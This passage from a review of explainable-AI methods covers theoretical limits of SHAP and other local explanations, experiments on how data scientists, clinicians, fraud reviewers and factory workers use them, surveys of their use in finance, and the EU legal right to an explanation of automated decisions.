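SHAP also fails, even though it uses the model's behaviour over the whole population. The marginal Shapley values for an applicant with an income of 2 and savings of 3 depend only on the average score and on the scores of inputs with an income of exactly 2 or savings of exactly 3. A decision tree of unlimited depth can put each of the n random people in a leaf so small that it contains no such inputs. The tree can then fit any labels and still produce the required Shapley values. Günther and colleagues prove the same for sums of deep trees that each use one feature, even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly for additive models.

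Limiting the tree's depth changes the result. A tree with K levels of splits has at most 2ᴷ leaves. Subtracting the sum of the Shapley values from the applicant's score gives the average score. A tree that has used all its leaves to fit the labels may have none left to bring its average to the required value, so SHAP becomes informative once n is large enough.

Explanations can also become informative by covering a region. An anchor is a rule such as "everyone with an income of at least 2 and savings of at least 2 is approved", which is true of the toy lender if the cut-off is 4. An anchor with no exceptions is informative even for trees of unlimited depth. So is a counterfactual that identifies the nearest input with a different decision, because every closer input must have the same decision as the original. Most software finds only a nearby input with a different decision, not necessarily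 the nearest, so it doesn't provide this guarantee. A gradient is informative for any differentiable model with bounded steepness if it comes with a proven limit on how much it changes within a stated distance.

### How far the theorems reach

The theorems by Bilodeau and colleagues and by Günther and colleagues concern the models that a class allows, and training may rarely produce the problematic ones. A lender might also guarantee that scores never fall as income rises, which would rule out the second lender's model in the earlier example. But the applicant would then know from the guarantee that a raise can't hurt, and the attribution would add nothing on that question.

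Bilodeau and colleagues offer evidence that the problem isn't confined to contrived models, including a calculation for the simple formula axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. At x = 1, and for a range of baselines, a complete and linear attribution differs in sign from the slope in at least a quarter of cases.

The other is an experiment on five tabular and three image data sets, with ten neural networks for each. For 20 test cases per data set, the researchers changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. On some tabular tasks, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better, perhaps because the networks were simpler there. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. The image tests changed single pixels, which few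 users care about, so the tabular tests are more relevant to practice. They are also fair, because people often read a positive SHAP value as advice to increase a feature.

In the result on informativeness, "not informative" means that an explanation puts no firm limit on the model's outputs for a finite group of other people. The explanation may still support a good guess about those outputs. For example, an anchor that holds for 99% of the people it covers is uninformative for unrestricted trees under this definition, because such trees can still fit any finite set of labels. But a person who knows only that they meet the rule has a 99% chance of approval, which is useful to know. Similarly, Shapley values reveal the average score whatever the model.

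The definition is lenient in the other direction, since an explanation passes if it reduces complexity by any amount. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say how much information a user needs, or how simple a model must be for an explanation to provide it. They note that some accurate image classifiers have low curvature, so a model can be simple in this sense and still perform well. Their results cover single shallow trees and arbitrary deep ones, but not boosted trees, which sum thousands of shallow trees. Even so, they find it hard to imagine current local explanations being suitable for audits or high-risk uses without a guarantee that the model is simple or the explanation stable. This demand is reasonable where an auditor needs certainty, but the theorems don't show that local explanations are useless to a developer looking for likely faults.

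Developers usually examine many explanations together. For the two lenders above, the attributions for applicants with incomes of 1.9 and 2.1 are 0.9 and 1.1 with the first lender, but 1.1 and 0.9 with the second, so a developer can tell the lenders apart from two explanations, though not from the single one above. The scores alone would also be enough, since each attribution is the score minus 1. In models with several features, a plot of many attributions can separate effects that are mixed together in the scores.

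More explanations don't remove the worst case, because the model can still behave differently for applicants who weren't examined. Günther and colleagues state that if every explanation in a set is uninformative, so is the whole set, however large. If the model is known to be reasonably simple, however, each explanation further limits how it could behave. They expect that enough explanations could then expose a discriminatory feature, but how many would be needed is an open question.

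Pooling explanations can also help people who distrust whoever supplied them. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor, or a group of users, who collects decisions with their explanations and checks whether they are consistent. For example, if a bank tells one applicant that everyone with her income is approved, but rejects another applicant with the same income, that explanation is false. A single applicant can't make this check because she has only one decision and one explanation. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries such an audit needs.

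## Experiments on the people who use explanations

A theorem can show what an ideal reader could infer from an explanation, but finding out what a radiologist or fraud analyst will do with one in a few seconds requires experiments. Researchers have run these experiments with data scientists, clinicians, factory workers and paid volunteers. Some explanations helped a great deal, and many made no measurable difference. The results are easy to misread without knowing what the comparison group saw.

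### Choosing a comparison group

The right control for an explanation is the same prediction without the explanation, because any improvement over unaided work might come entirely from the prediction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment that separated the two effects. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans and were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. The prediction and map together raised accuracy by 6 percentage points, but adding the map to the prediction raised it by only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

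People may react to the mere presence of a chart. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) controlled for this in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* by including a "placebo explanation" in a large experiment. They found that attributions were only marginally useful to people making decisions, and in some cases led to worse decisions.

Average accuracy also may not show whether an explanation helped people tell a model's good outputs from its bad ones or just made them agree with the model more often. Suppose a model is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, and an explanation raises users' agreement with it by 10 percentage points, whether it is right or wrong. Users' accuracy then rises by 9 points from the cases where the model is right and falls by 1 point from the others, a net gain of 8, although they are no better at spotting errors. If the model were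 right only 40% of the time, the same explanation would lower accuracy by 2 points. To detect over-reliance, or following a model when it is wrong, researchers need to report results for the two kinds of case separately or test people with a model that the researchers know is faulty.

### Data scientists and SHAP plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Some saw SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model, and the others saw plots of a generalised additive model (GAM), an interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature. The two models were about equally accurate.

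The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike, although any expression of confusion or suspicion counted. One participant noticed the spike and admitted not knowing the reason for it, but decided that it "makes sense" because the plot showed it so clearly. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, but they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

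Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, randomly assigning each person to SHAP or the GAM, and to normal or scrambled plots. In the scrambled plots, they rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw these plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they took in some of the content. But they considered the model just as ready to deploy as the others did, and few people in any group voiced suspicions about the data, the model or the tool.

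Many participants did not know what the plots measured. When asked what the score axis represented, 5.6% described it accurately for plots of a single prediction, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two kinds of plot. Around half misunderstood the axis completely, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions or the true labels. These figures combine SHAP and GAM users, and repeating the axis title did not count as an accurate description. GAM users answered more questions about the plots correctly than SHAP users did, and with less mental effort. Participants with more machine learning experience also read the plots better, and they were less willing to deploy the model.

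Every participant had a tool, so the study can't show whether data scientists would have found more problems, or fewer, without the plots. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It observed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists using SHAP on passenger data from the Titanic. The novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and the experts 74.2%, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups this small. How they worked is more informative. Novices let the SHAP plots guide their exploration and risked relying on them too much. Experts began with their own hypotheses and consulted the plots selectively, which protected them from some errors but made them slower to change their minds.

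### Finding a faulty model

Researchers can also deliberately train a faulty model and test whether people notice. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and saliency maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. One model was sound, while others had faults such as having been trained on mislabelled data or having learned to recognise the background instead of the dog.

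The testers rejected the model trained on mislabelled data, giving it median ratings of 1 or 2, but they said they had relied mainly on its wrong predictions, which they could have seen without a map. The model that relied on backgrounds was a better test of the maps. Its median rating was 2 with the gradient, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for the sound model. Most testers noticed that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model. All the testers saw maps, so the ratings of these two models might have differed even without them.

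In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added a control group that saw only predictions. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and warned some participants that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal in the images. They tested SmoothGrad and two other methods, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes. Influence functions rank training images by their effect on a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

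| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that no method worked for people without a warning, because a rating of 3 is not a rejection. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. SmoothGrad maps still seem to have raised some doubt about the faulty model. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions rated both models 4, while those who saw the maps rated the faulty one 3 and the sound one 4. Influence functions lowered the ratings of both models, so they did not help people tell them apart.

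Tests without human participants suggest why a warning matters. In one, researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto some X-rays of hands so that a network would learn to use it. The maps highlighted the tag, but only on images that contained it, so a developer had to know which images to inspect. They also highlighted the tag for a network that did not rely on it, which would be a false alarm. When the irrelevant signal was a blurred background instead of a visible object, the maps did not reliably reveal it.

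*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some post-hoc explanations may reveal such signals even when the user does not know about them. However, it evaluates explanations with an automatic measure, and a person looking at a few heat maps may miss a difference that software can detect between two sets of them.

Experiments can also make debugging look easier than it is. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that researchers often use their knowledge of the fault to choose which cases to show. A developer with a large data set doesn't know the fault in advance, and most of the cases she could inspect will have correct predictions and sensible explanations. One promising way to narrow the search is to group similar explanations and inspect a few from each group.

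### Reviewing risky cases

Most users have to decide about one case at a time rather than debug the whole model. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues studied such decisions in an experiment where 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five data sets, including real card payments, loan applications and maternal health records. Participants saw the model's score, a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They then decided whether the case was a risk, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

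The researchers kept the chart's layout the same and varied the value function behind it. They compared eight versions of Shapley values with a control that had no explanation. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means a correct decision, higher confidence or a rating of "clear" was more likely. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

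| How the version fills in unknown features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| With averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Evenly from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal, each feature separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| From counterfactual cases | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
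| From cases with selected scores | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably improved accuracy. None made reviews faster, and the version that fills in zeros made a typical review about 16% longer. But reviewers became more confident, most of all with conditional values, counterfactual cases and averages. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that more confidence without better accuracy could lead to over-reliance. The evidence for that is indirect, because a reviewer can feel surer of her decisions and still overrule the model as often as before.

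The accuracy figures are also imprecise. For the highest, 1.19, the standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.7. If reviewers were right 75% of the time without an explanation, they could be right anywhere from 71% to 84% of the time with one. The experiment found no benefit, but it doesn't rule out a useful one. It also included only five professional fraud analysts, too few to show much about whether people who do this work every day would gain more.

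The same study found that automatic metrics did not predict how people responded to explanations. The version that fills in zeros had the best deletion score, but reviewers found it the least clear. The version based on cases with selected scores did best on insertion and concentrated the credit on the fewest features, but reviewers also found it confusing. Across individual cases, no metric was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated the credit on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, contrary to the common assumption that shorter explanations are easier to use.

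This mismatch concerns what reviewers reported, since their accuracy differed too little between versions for any metric to predict it. The metrics can still be useful, because a deletion score is meant to measure faithfulness, and a faithful explanation of a complicated model may well be confusing. But it is a mistake to choose an explanation for its deletion score and assume that people will work better with it.

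People's preferences are not a reliable substitute for measuring their performance either. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked 455 online participants which of two explanations was better. For images, participants preferred similar examples from the training data over methods such as SHAP, LIME and saliency maps in 89.6% of the comparisons that included such examples. For text, they preferred LIME's highlighted words in 70.4% of the comparisons that included them. None of them had to use the explanation to make a decision, and the data scientists who saw scrambled SHAP plots show that people can be content with a wrong explanation. Even such limited tests are often missing. In *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics*, Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues (2025) found that only 44% of the 43 papers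 they analysed proposed any human-centred validation.

### Heat maps for factory workers and radiologists

The best evidence that explanations can help comes from two randomised experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In both, the treatment group saw the model's score with a heat map, and the control group saw only the score. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

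The first experiment took place at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Forty-eight workers, with an average of almost 14 years' experience, inspected 200 photographs of circuit boards, of which 28 showed defects such as a missing component. Everyone had a photograph of a faultless board for reference. The heat maps raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faultless and defective boards, from 88.6% to 96.3%. Workers with heat maps found 93% of the defects, compared with 82% for the others, and spent no longer on each board.

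In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lung lesions. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% in the group without heat maps and 83.8% in the group with them. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. That works out to about 68% of the healthy X-rays correctly cleared without heat maps and 77% with them.

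In both experiments, people who saw only the score did worse on average than the model alone, and people with heat maps did slightly better than the model. But the heat maps changed people's behaviour differently in each experiment.

| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers agreed with the model when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers agreed with the model when it was wrong | 13.6% | 3.1% |
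| Radiologists agreed with the model when it was right | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists agreed with the model when it was wrong | 42.3% | 49.2% |

The factory workers became better at telling the model's correct outputs from its errors. The radiologists agreed with the model more often in both situations. This helped them because the model was right on most of the X-rays, and a message telling them to trust it more might have produced much of the same improvement.

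The figures for wrong predictions come from only a few images. Judging by its reported accuracy, the model made five errors on the 200 boards and five on the 50 X-rays, so one unusual image could shift the results considerably. Defects or lesions appeared in 14% of the images, which is more than in normal work. The rate was the same for both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but the benefit could be larger or smaller where defects are rare.

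### A biased diagnostic model

If radiologists agree more with a model whether it is right or wrong, the danger should be visible when the model is bad. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested clinicians with a standard model and with systematically biased ones. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each reviewed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the model's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

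Clinicians diagnosed patients more accurately with the standard model and its explanations, by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline, but this gain includes the benefit of the model's predictions. Senoner and colleagues put the improvement over predictions alone at 1.5 points, and suggest it may have been small because participants also encountered biased models, which could have reduced their trust.

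Jabbour and colleagues found that biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points and that explanations did not prevent the drop. Accuracy was 2.3 points higher with explanations than without, but the difference was not statistically significant. To use a heat map as a warning, a clinician must know which parts of the image a sound model would rely on and treat a mismatch as a reason to disregard the prediction. The testers who rated dog classifiers often did the first but not the second.

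### Evidence that users can check

Unlike the clinicians and fraud reviewers, the factory workers could check for themselves what an explanation pointed to. When a heat map highlighted a corner of a circuit board, they could compare that corner with the reference photograph and see whether a component was missing. It hardly mattered whether the map described the network faithfully, because the workers used it to decide where to look and then judged the board themselves.

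A radiologist can look at a highlighted patch of lung too, but has no picture of the same patient's lung without a lesion, and a faint shadow may remain ambiguous. A fraud reviewer can confirm that a customer is 70, as the chart shows, but can't tell from the chart whether being 70 makes fraud more likely. Similarly, a loan officer at the toy lender could look up the applicant's savings but couldn't tell from the file whether savings deserve 3 of the points.

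Another result from the factory task supports this explanation. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with online workers who had no inspection experience, heat maps still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory staff. Expertise therefore can't account for most of the benefit, and people don't need it to compare two photographs. Naqvi and colleagues also cite research in which well-designed explanations helped people better judge when to rely on a model by making its outputs easier to verify.

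The comparison between studies is suggestive at best, because they differ in many other ways too. The factory model was right on 97.5% of the images and the X-ray model on 90%, and the fraud reviewers worked with tables instead of pictures. A direct test would keep the task and the model fixed and give only some inspectors the reference photograph. If the ability to check is what matters, heat maps should be much less helpful to inspectors without the photograph, and might even lead them to accept more of the model's errors.

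## Who uses these methods, and how they choose

Researchers showed explanations to the inspectors, radiologists and fraud reviewers in those experiments, but in ordinary work the usual reader is an engineer. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 30 people at some 20 organisations about how they used explanations of single predictions. Engineers and data scientists mostly used them to check a model before release, and the people affected by its decisions rarely saw them. Feature attribution was by far the most popular technique, and Shapley values were its most common form.

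The paper lists eight deployments. Engineers read the explanations in five of them, including a smile detector and a model for distributing cash. Loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators each read them in one of the other three. The paper lists no borrowers or policyholders as readers. In the three deployments where the readers weren't engineers, the organisation judged its explanations by completeness, meaning whether the attributions add up correctly. Shapley values pass this check with any value function, so the check can't reveal a poorly chosen one.

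Interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations in-house. Attributions often contradicted the organisation's own experts, partly because models had picked up coincidental patterns, so some organisations had an expert vet explanations before users saw them. Some kinds of explanation took too long to compute while a customer waited, and some risked leaking private data. Many organisations also had no clear idea why they wanted explanations, and in some, producing them became a formality.

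Judging explanations by whether experts agree with them makes sense for debugging, because engineers can investigate surprising attributions. It makes less sense for deciding which explanations customers see, since a faithful explanation of a faulty model should look wrong to an expert.

Bhatt and colleagues also interviewed about 20 data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. The data scientists wanted to find the inputs on which a model did badly, drop redundant features, and learn when a change in incoming data affected a feature the model relied on. Some also needed reasons to give customers or evidence for internal auditors. Most of these needs concern the model's general behaviour, yet none of the study's interviewees who had deployed explanations reported using a global method.

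These interviews are several years old and don't provide percentages. Most of the organisations that had deployed explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they were probably more interested than other organisations in explaining decisions to the public.

### Figures from finance and medicine

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gives firmer numbers, from a survey of 118 firms that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. Three-quarters of the firms used AI, and 81% of those used some method of explanation. The most popular methods were feature importance (a general ranking of features), at 72%, and SHAP, at 64%. It is unclear whether these shares refer to all AI users or only to those with an explanation method. If they refer only to the second group, about 52% of AI users used SHAP.

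SHAP suits many of the models these firms run. Gradient-boosted models made up 32% of all reported uses of AI, compared with 10% for transformers, and TreeSHAP quickly computes exact Shapley values for boosted trees. More than half of the firms used three or more explanation methods, so many have presumably had to decide what to do when methods disagree.

The survey counted firms, so a bank that once ran SHAP during validation counts the same as a bank that uses it to write reasons for every rejected applicant. Using a method also doesn't mean that a firm understands its model. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 46% said they only partly understood their AI technologies, largely because other companies had built them, and 34% said they understood them completely.

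The mix of systems has since changed. When the regulators repeated the survey in 2026, 86% of 196 firms used AI, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Different firms took part in 2024, so the two surveys are only loosely comparable. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) puts generative AI at 56% of reported systems. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, were 17% of reported uses. For systems built in-house, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for systems they had bought.

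The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants thought that tracing how inputs lead to outputs, as attribution methods try to do, was no longer workable for increasingly complex models. They wanted more testing and monitoring of results instead.

Comparable figures for medicine are hard to find. The only healthcare deployment that Bhatt and colleagues list concerned access to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, and its engineers used counterfactual explanations instead of attributions. The biomedical survey by Eshkiki and colleagues covers research papers, and the experiments with clinicians show how doctors respond to heat maps, but neither shows how many hospitals use them.

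### Choosing by convenience

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 people who had used post-hoc methods about a recent project. Twenty-four of them (70.6%) had used feature attribution, and they named 16 techniques. The table gives the most common answers to three questions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| Question | Share of the 34 respondents |
|---|---|
| Why this method? | Easy to implement or well documented 52.9%, popular 47.1%, backed by rigorous research 29.4% |
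| How did you check that the explanations were correct? | Against expert knowledge 44.1%, sanity checks 38.2%, a quantitative metric 35.3%, no check 23.5%, a user study 11.8% |
| What was difficult? | Checking quality 44.1%, understanding the results or explaining them to users 44.1%, fitting the method into existing work 38.2%, computing power or data 29.4%, setting parameters 26.5%, choosing a method 23.5% |

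A well-documented, popular method is a reasonable choice, since other users will have found many of its bugs. But people who choose for convenience are also likely to accept the default settings. LIME's default kernel width grows with the number of columns, and SHAP's default value function varies between versions of the software. Nine respondents said it was unclear how to set the parameters. Others may have had the same problem without noticing, because the software runs even if the user never thinks about its settings.

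Eight people had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of them assumed they were because the explanations matched their expectations. The most common check, comparing explanations with expert knowledge, has a similar weakness.

Most respondents were nevertheless satisfied, with 44.1% saying the methods had helped significantly and 32.4% moderately. Only one person said they hadn't helped at all. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people with good experiences may have been more willing to take part. They also cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists were enthusiastic about plots they misread.

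The sample of 34 is small and mostly academic, with only six people from industry. Even if it had been random, the true share who didn't know how to check quality could be from about 29% to 61%. The survey suggests that these difficulties are common, but it is weaker evidence of their exact frequency.

Another nine respondents had used only interpretable models, and Moshkovitz and colleagues left them out of the main figures. Six of the nine chose their method for its research backing, and seven said it helped significantly. Nobody needs to test whether an interpretable model's explanation matches the model. Even so, three of the nine did not know how to check the quality of their explanations, perhaps because an explanation can match the model and still be useless to its reader.

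When asked what the explanations were for, 58.8% of the 34 respondents chose enhancing trust, and the same share chose understanding patterns in data. Slightly fewer (52.9%) chose debugging, and only 8.8% chose complying with regulations. Attributions describe a model, so using them to understand data depends on the model having learned the right patterns.

### Attributions read as facts about the world

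Business researchers often skip that condition. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched more than 700 business papers that cited LIME or SHAP and collected 150 that used them to explain a model. In 63 of these (42%), the researchers clearly drew conclusions about the world from the attributions, and another 15% used ambiguous wording. They typically concluded that a factor raises or lowers an outcome, that it matters more than another factor, or that it is among the few that matter most. For example, one paper used SHAP values to tell hotel managers what drives guest satisfaction.

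Leading journals were no better at preventing this problem, publishing 76% of the 63 papers with it and 73% of all 150. Classifying the papers required judgement, since "income has a positive impact" could be careless shorthand for income's impact on the prediction.

To test whether such conclusions hold, Ragodos and colleagues built a case where they knew the truth.

1. They generated 5,000 imaginary loan applicants with ten features, and approved or rejected each one using a weighted sum of the features plus some noise.
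2. They trained a neural network on 80% of the applicants. It predicted the decision correctly for 86% of the rest.
3. They explained its predictions for 100 applicants with SHAP and with LIME, whose quartile bins they switched off.
4. They compared each attribution with the true effect of the feature in three ways: whether the signs matched, whether the features came in the same order, and whether the top few features were the same.

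SHAP did no better on signs and order than random numbers did. LIME did better than SHAP on all three comparisons, but Ragodos and colleagues considered its results unsatisfactory too.

John, an imaginary applicant, had no late payments in the past two years, while the average applicant had about 12. The number of late payments received his largest positive SHAP value. That is a reasonable explanation of his own case, because his clean record helped him, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude from the positive sign that late payments help applicants.

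This happens because, in a weighted sum of independent features, a feature's Shapley value is the person's value minus the average, times the coefficient. The Shapley value therefore has the opposite sign to the coefficient for anyone below average on that feature. The table shows this for a version of the toy lender that adds income and savings instead of multiplying them.

| Applicant's income | Shapley value of income | Effect of one more unit of income |
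|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |

If half the applicants have below-average incomes, the sign will be wrong for half of them even when the model is perfect. SHAP's poor score on signs is therefore not evidence of a fault, because SHAP measures contributions rather than slopes. A researcher could still find the direction of income's effect from a beeswarm plot of many applicants, which for this lender would show high incomes on the right and low ones on the left.

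Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each Shapley value by the feature's distance from its average, which turns the contribution back into a slope. This raised the average rank correlation with the true order from near 0 to about 0.6. For the original toy lender, who multiplies, it turns the applicant's Shapley values of 2 and 3 into 2 and 1.5, the coefficients LIME gave at a kernel width of 1. It doesn't work for anyone very close to the average, because it then divides by almost zero.

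Even after this correction, the slopes belong to the model, and the model may have learned something other than the true rule. Several conditions made the mismatch worse:

- Poor predictions. Ragodos and colleagues compared networks that ranked a random approved applicant above a random rejected one 60%, 93% and 99% of the time. Attributions from the better networks were closer to the truth, but even the best network's were not fully correct.
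- Related features. In the simulation, married applicants were more likely to have someone co-sign the loan. Both SHAP and LIME almost never gave marriage the right sign, although they did better when the two features were independent.
- Many features. In 100 further data sets with independent features and no noise, uncorrected SHAP values generally had the right sign less than half the time once there were more than about 20 features. LIME was right about half the time, which is harder to excuse because its coefficients are supposed to be slopes.

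Averaging 100 runs of LIME improved its agreement with the truth. Explaining a network with two hidden units instead of 100 also helped, and the smaller network predicted almost as well. Giving LIME 10,000 copies and an extremely wide kernel helped too, but LIME is then close to an ordinary regression on the model's outputs. A researcher who wants to know about borrowers could run that regression on the actual outcomes instead.

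None of these measures removed the problem, even though the test was an easy one in which the true rule was a simple weighted sum. When effects are nonlinear or interact, there is no single slope to recover. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers may use attributions to suggest hypotheses but should test those hypotheses by other means.

### What gets published and what a deployed system needs

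Moshkovitz and colleagues' count of claims in 617 conference papers helps explain why users get so little help with these choices. The researchers had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed, then checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%. The 12% error rate is about as large as some of the reported shares, so the small percentages are rough. The counts are also only indirect evidence of what reviewers reward, because they show what conferences publish.

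Most papers (77%) propose a new method. A lender gains more from using the same method every year, because it can compare this year's reasons with last year's and its staff learn to recognise the method's failures. When 24 people use 16 techniques, there are few users of each technique to learn from.

The research is also moving away from the methods in use. Only 18% of the papers were mainly about feature attribution or saliency maps, while 31% were about concept-based explanations and 19% about mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. Images were the most common application, at 46%. A bank with a boosted-tree model of loan applications needs advice on background data and correlated columns, which much of this work doesn't address.

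Papers are much more likely to test explanations on models than on people. Some 56% reported a test of faithfulness, and 11% reported a study with users. About 20% of papers at two conferences on computer vision and language included a user study, and such studies are more common in research on human–computer interaction, which the count left out. An organisation needs to know whether its staff make better decisions with the explanation. The fraud-review experiment showed that a good deletion score does not indicate whether reviewers find an explanation clear. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose checking each automatic measure against people's performance on a particular task, then using it as a cheaper substitute for testing people on that task only.

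People who use explanations at work also need to be able to act on them. About 18% of the papers studied explanations that users could interact with, while most presented a fixed output. A developer who sees a suspicious attribution can retrain the model, but a loan officer may only be able to overrule it or refer the case to a colleague. Moshkovitz and colleagues want designers to specify what a user may change after seeing an explanation, who has the authority to change it, and how the correction reaches the model. Customers must also be able to understand the explanation. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA, in its 2026 review of firms' practice, criticised technical explanations that consumers can't follow.

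Deep learning researchers found what worked long before they had a theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that this precedent does not justify the many new explanation methods, because deep learning had a clear measure of success, predictive accuracy, and explanation research has nothing equivalent. For debugging, experiments in which researchers plant a fault and count how many people find it come close to such a measure, because the researchers know the right answer in advance. Such a test is harder to devise for rejected applicants, who want different things from an explanation.

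## Legal duties to explain a decision

Laws in Europe and the United States give some rejected applicants a right to know why they were rejected. The main laws specify what an explanation must contain, or what a person must be able to do with it, but let the company decide how to produce it. None of them mentions LIME, Shapley values or any other method.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

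In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that later handled the dispute, the score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, even though the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

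The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how much the company had to disclose. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the CJEU instead held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach a specific result. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used, so that she can give her point of view and contest the decision. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough, but the model's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it.

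The judges also suggested that the Vienna court could find it enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which a list of Shapley values doesn't provide. Suppose the toy lender, which multiplies income by savings, approves scores of 8 or more. The applicant with an income of 2 and savings of 3 scores 6, so the lender refuses her. An income of about 2.67 or savings of 4 would have been enough, but neither figure appears in her Shapley values of 2 and 3.

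Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that such a blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

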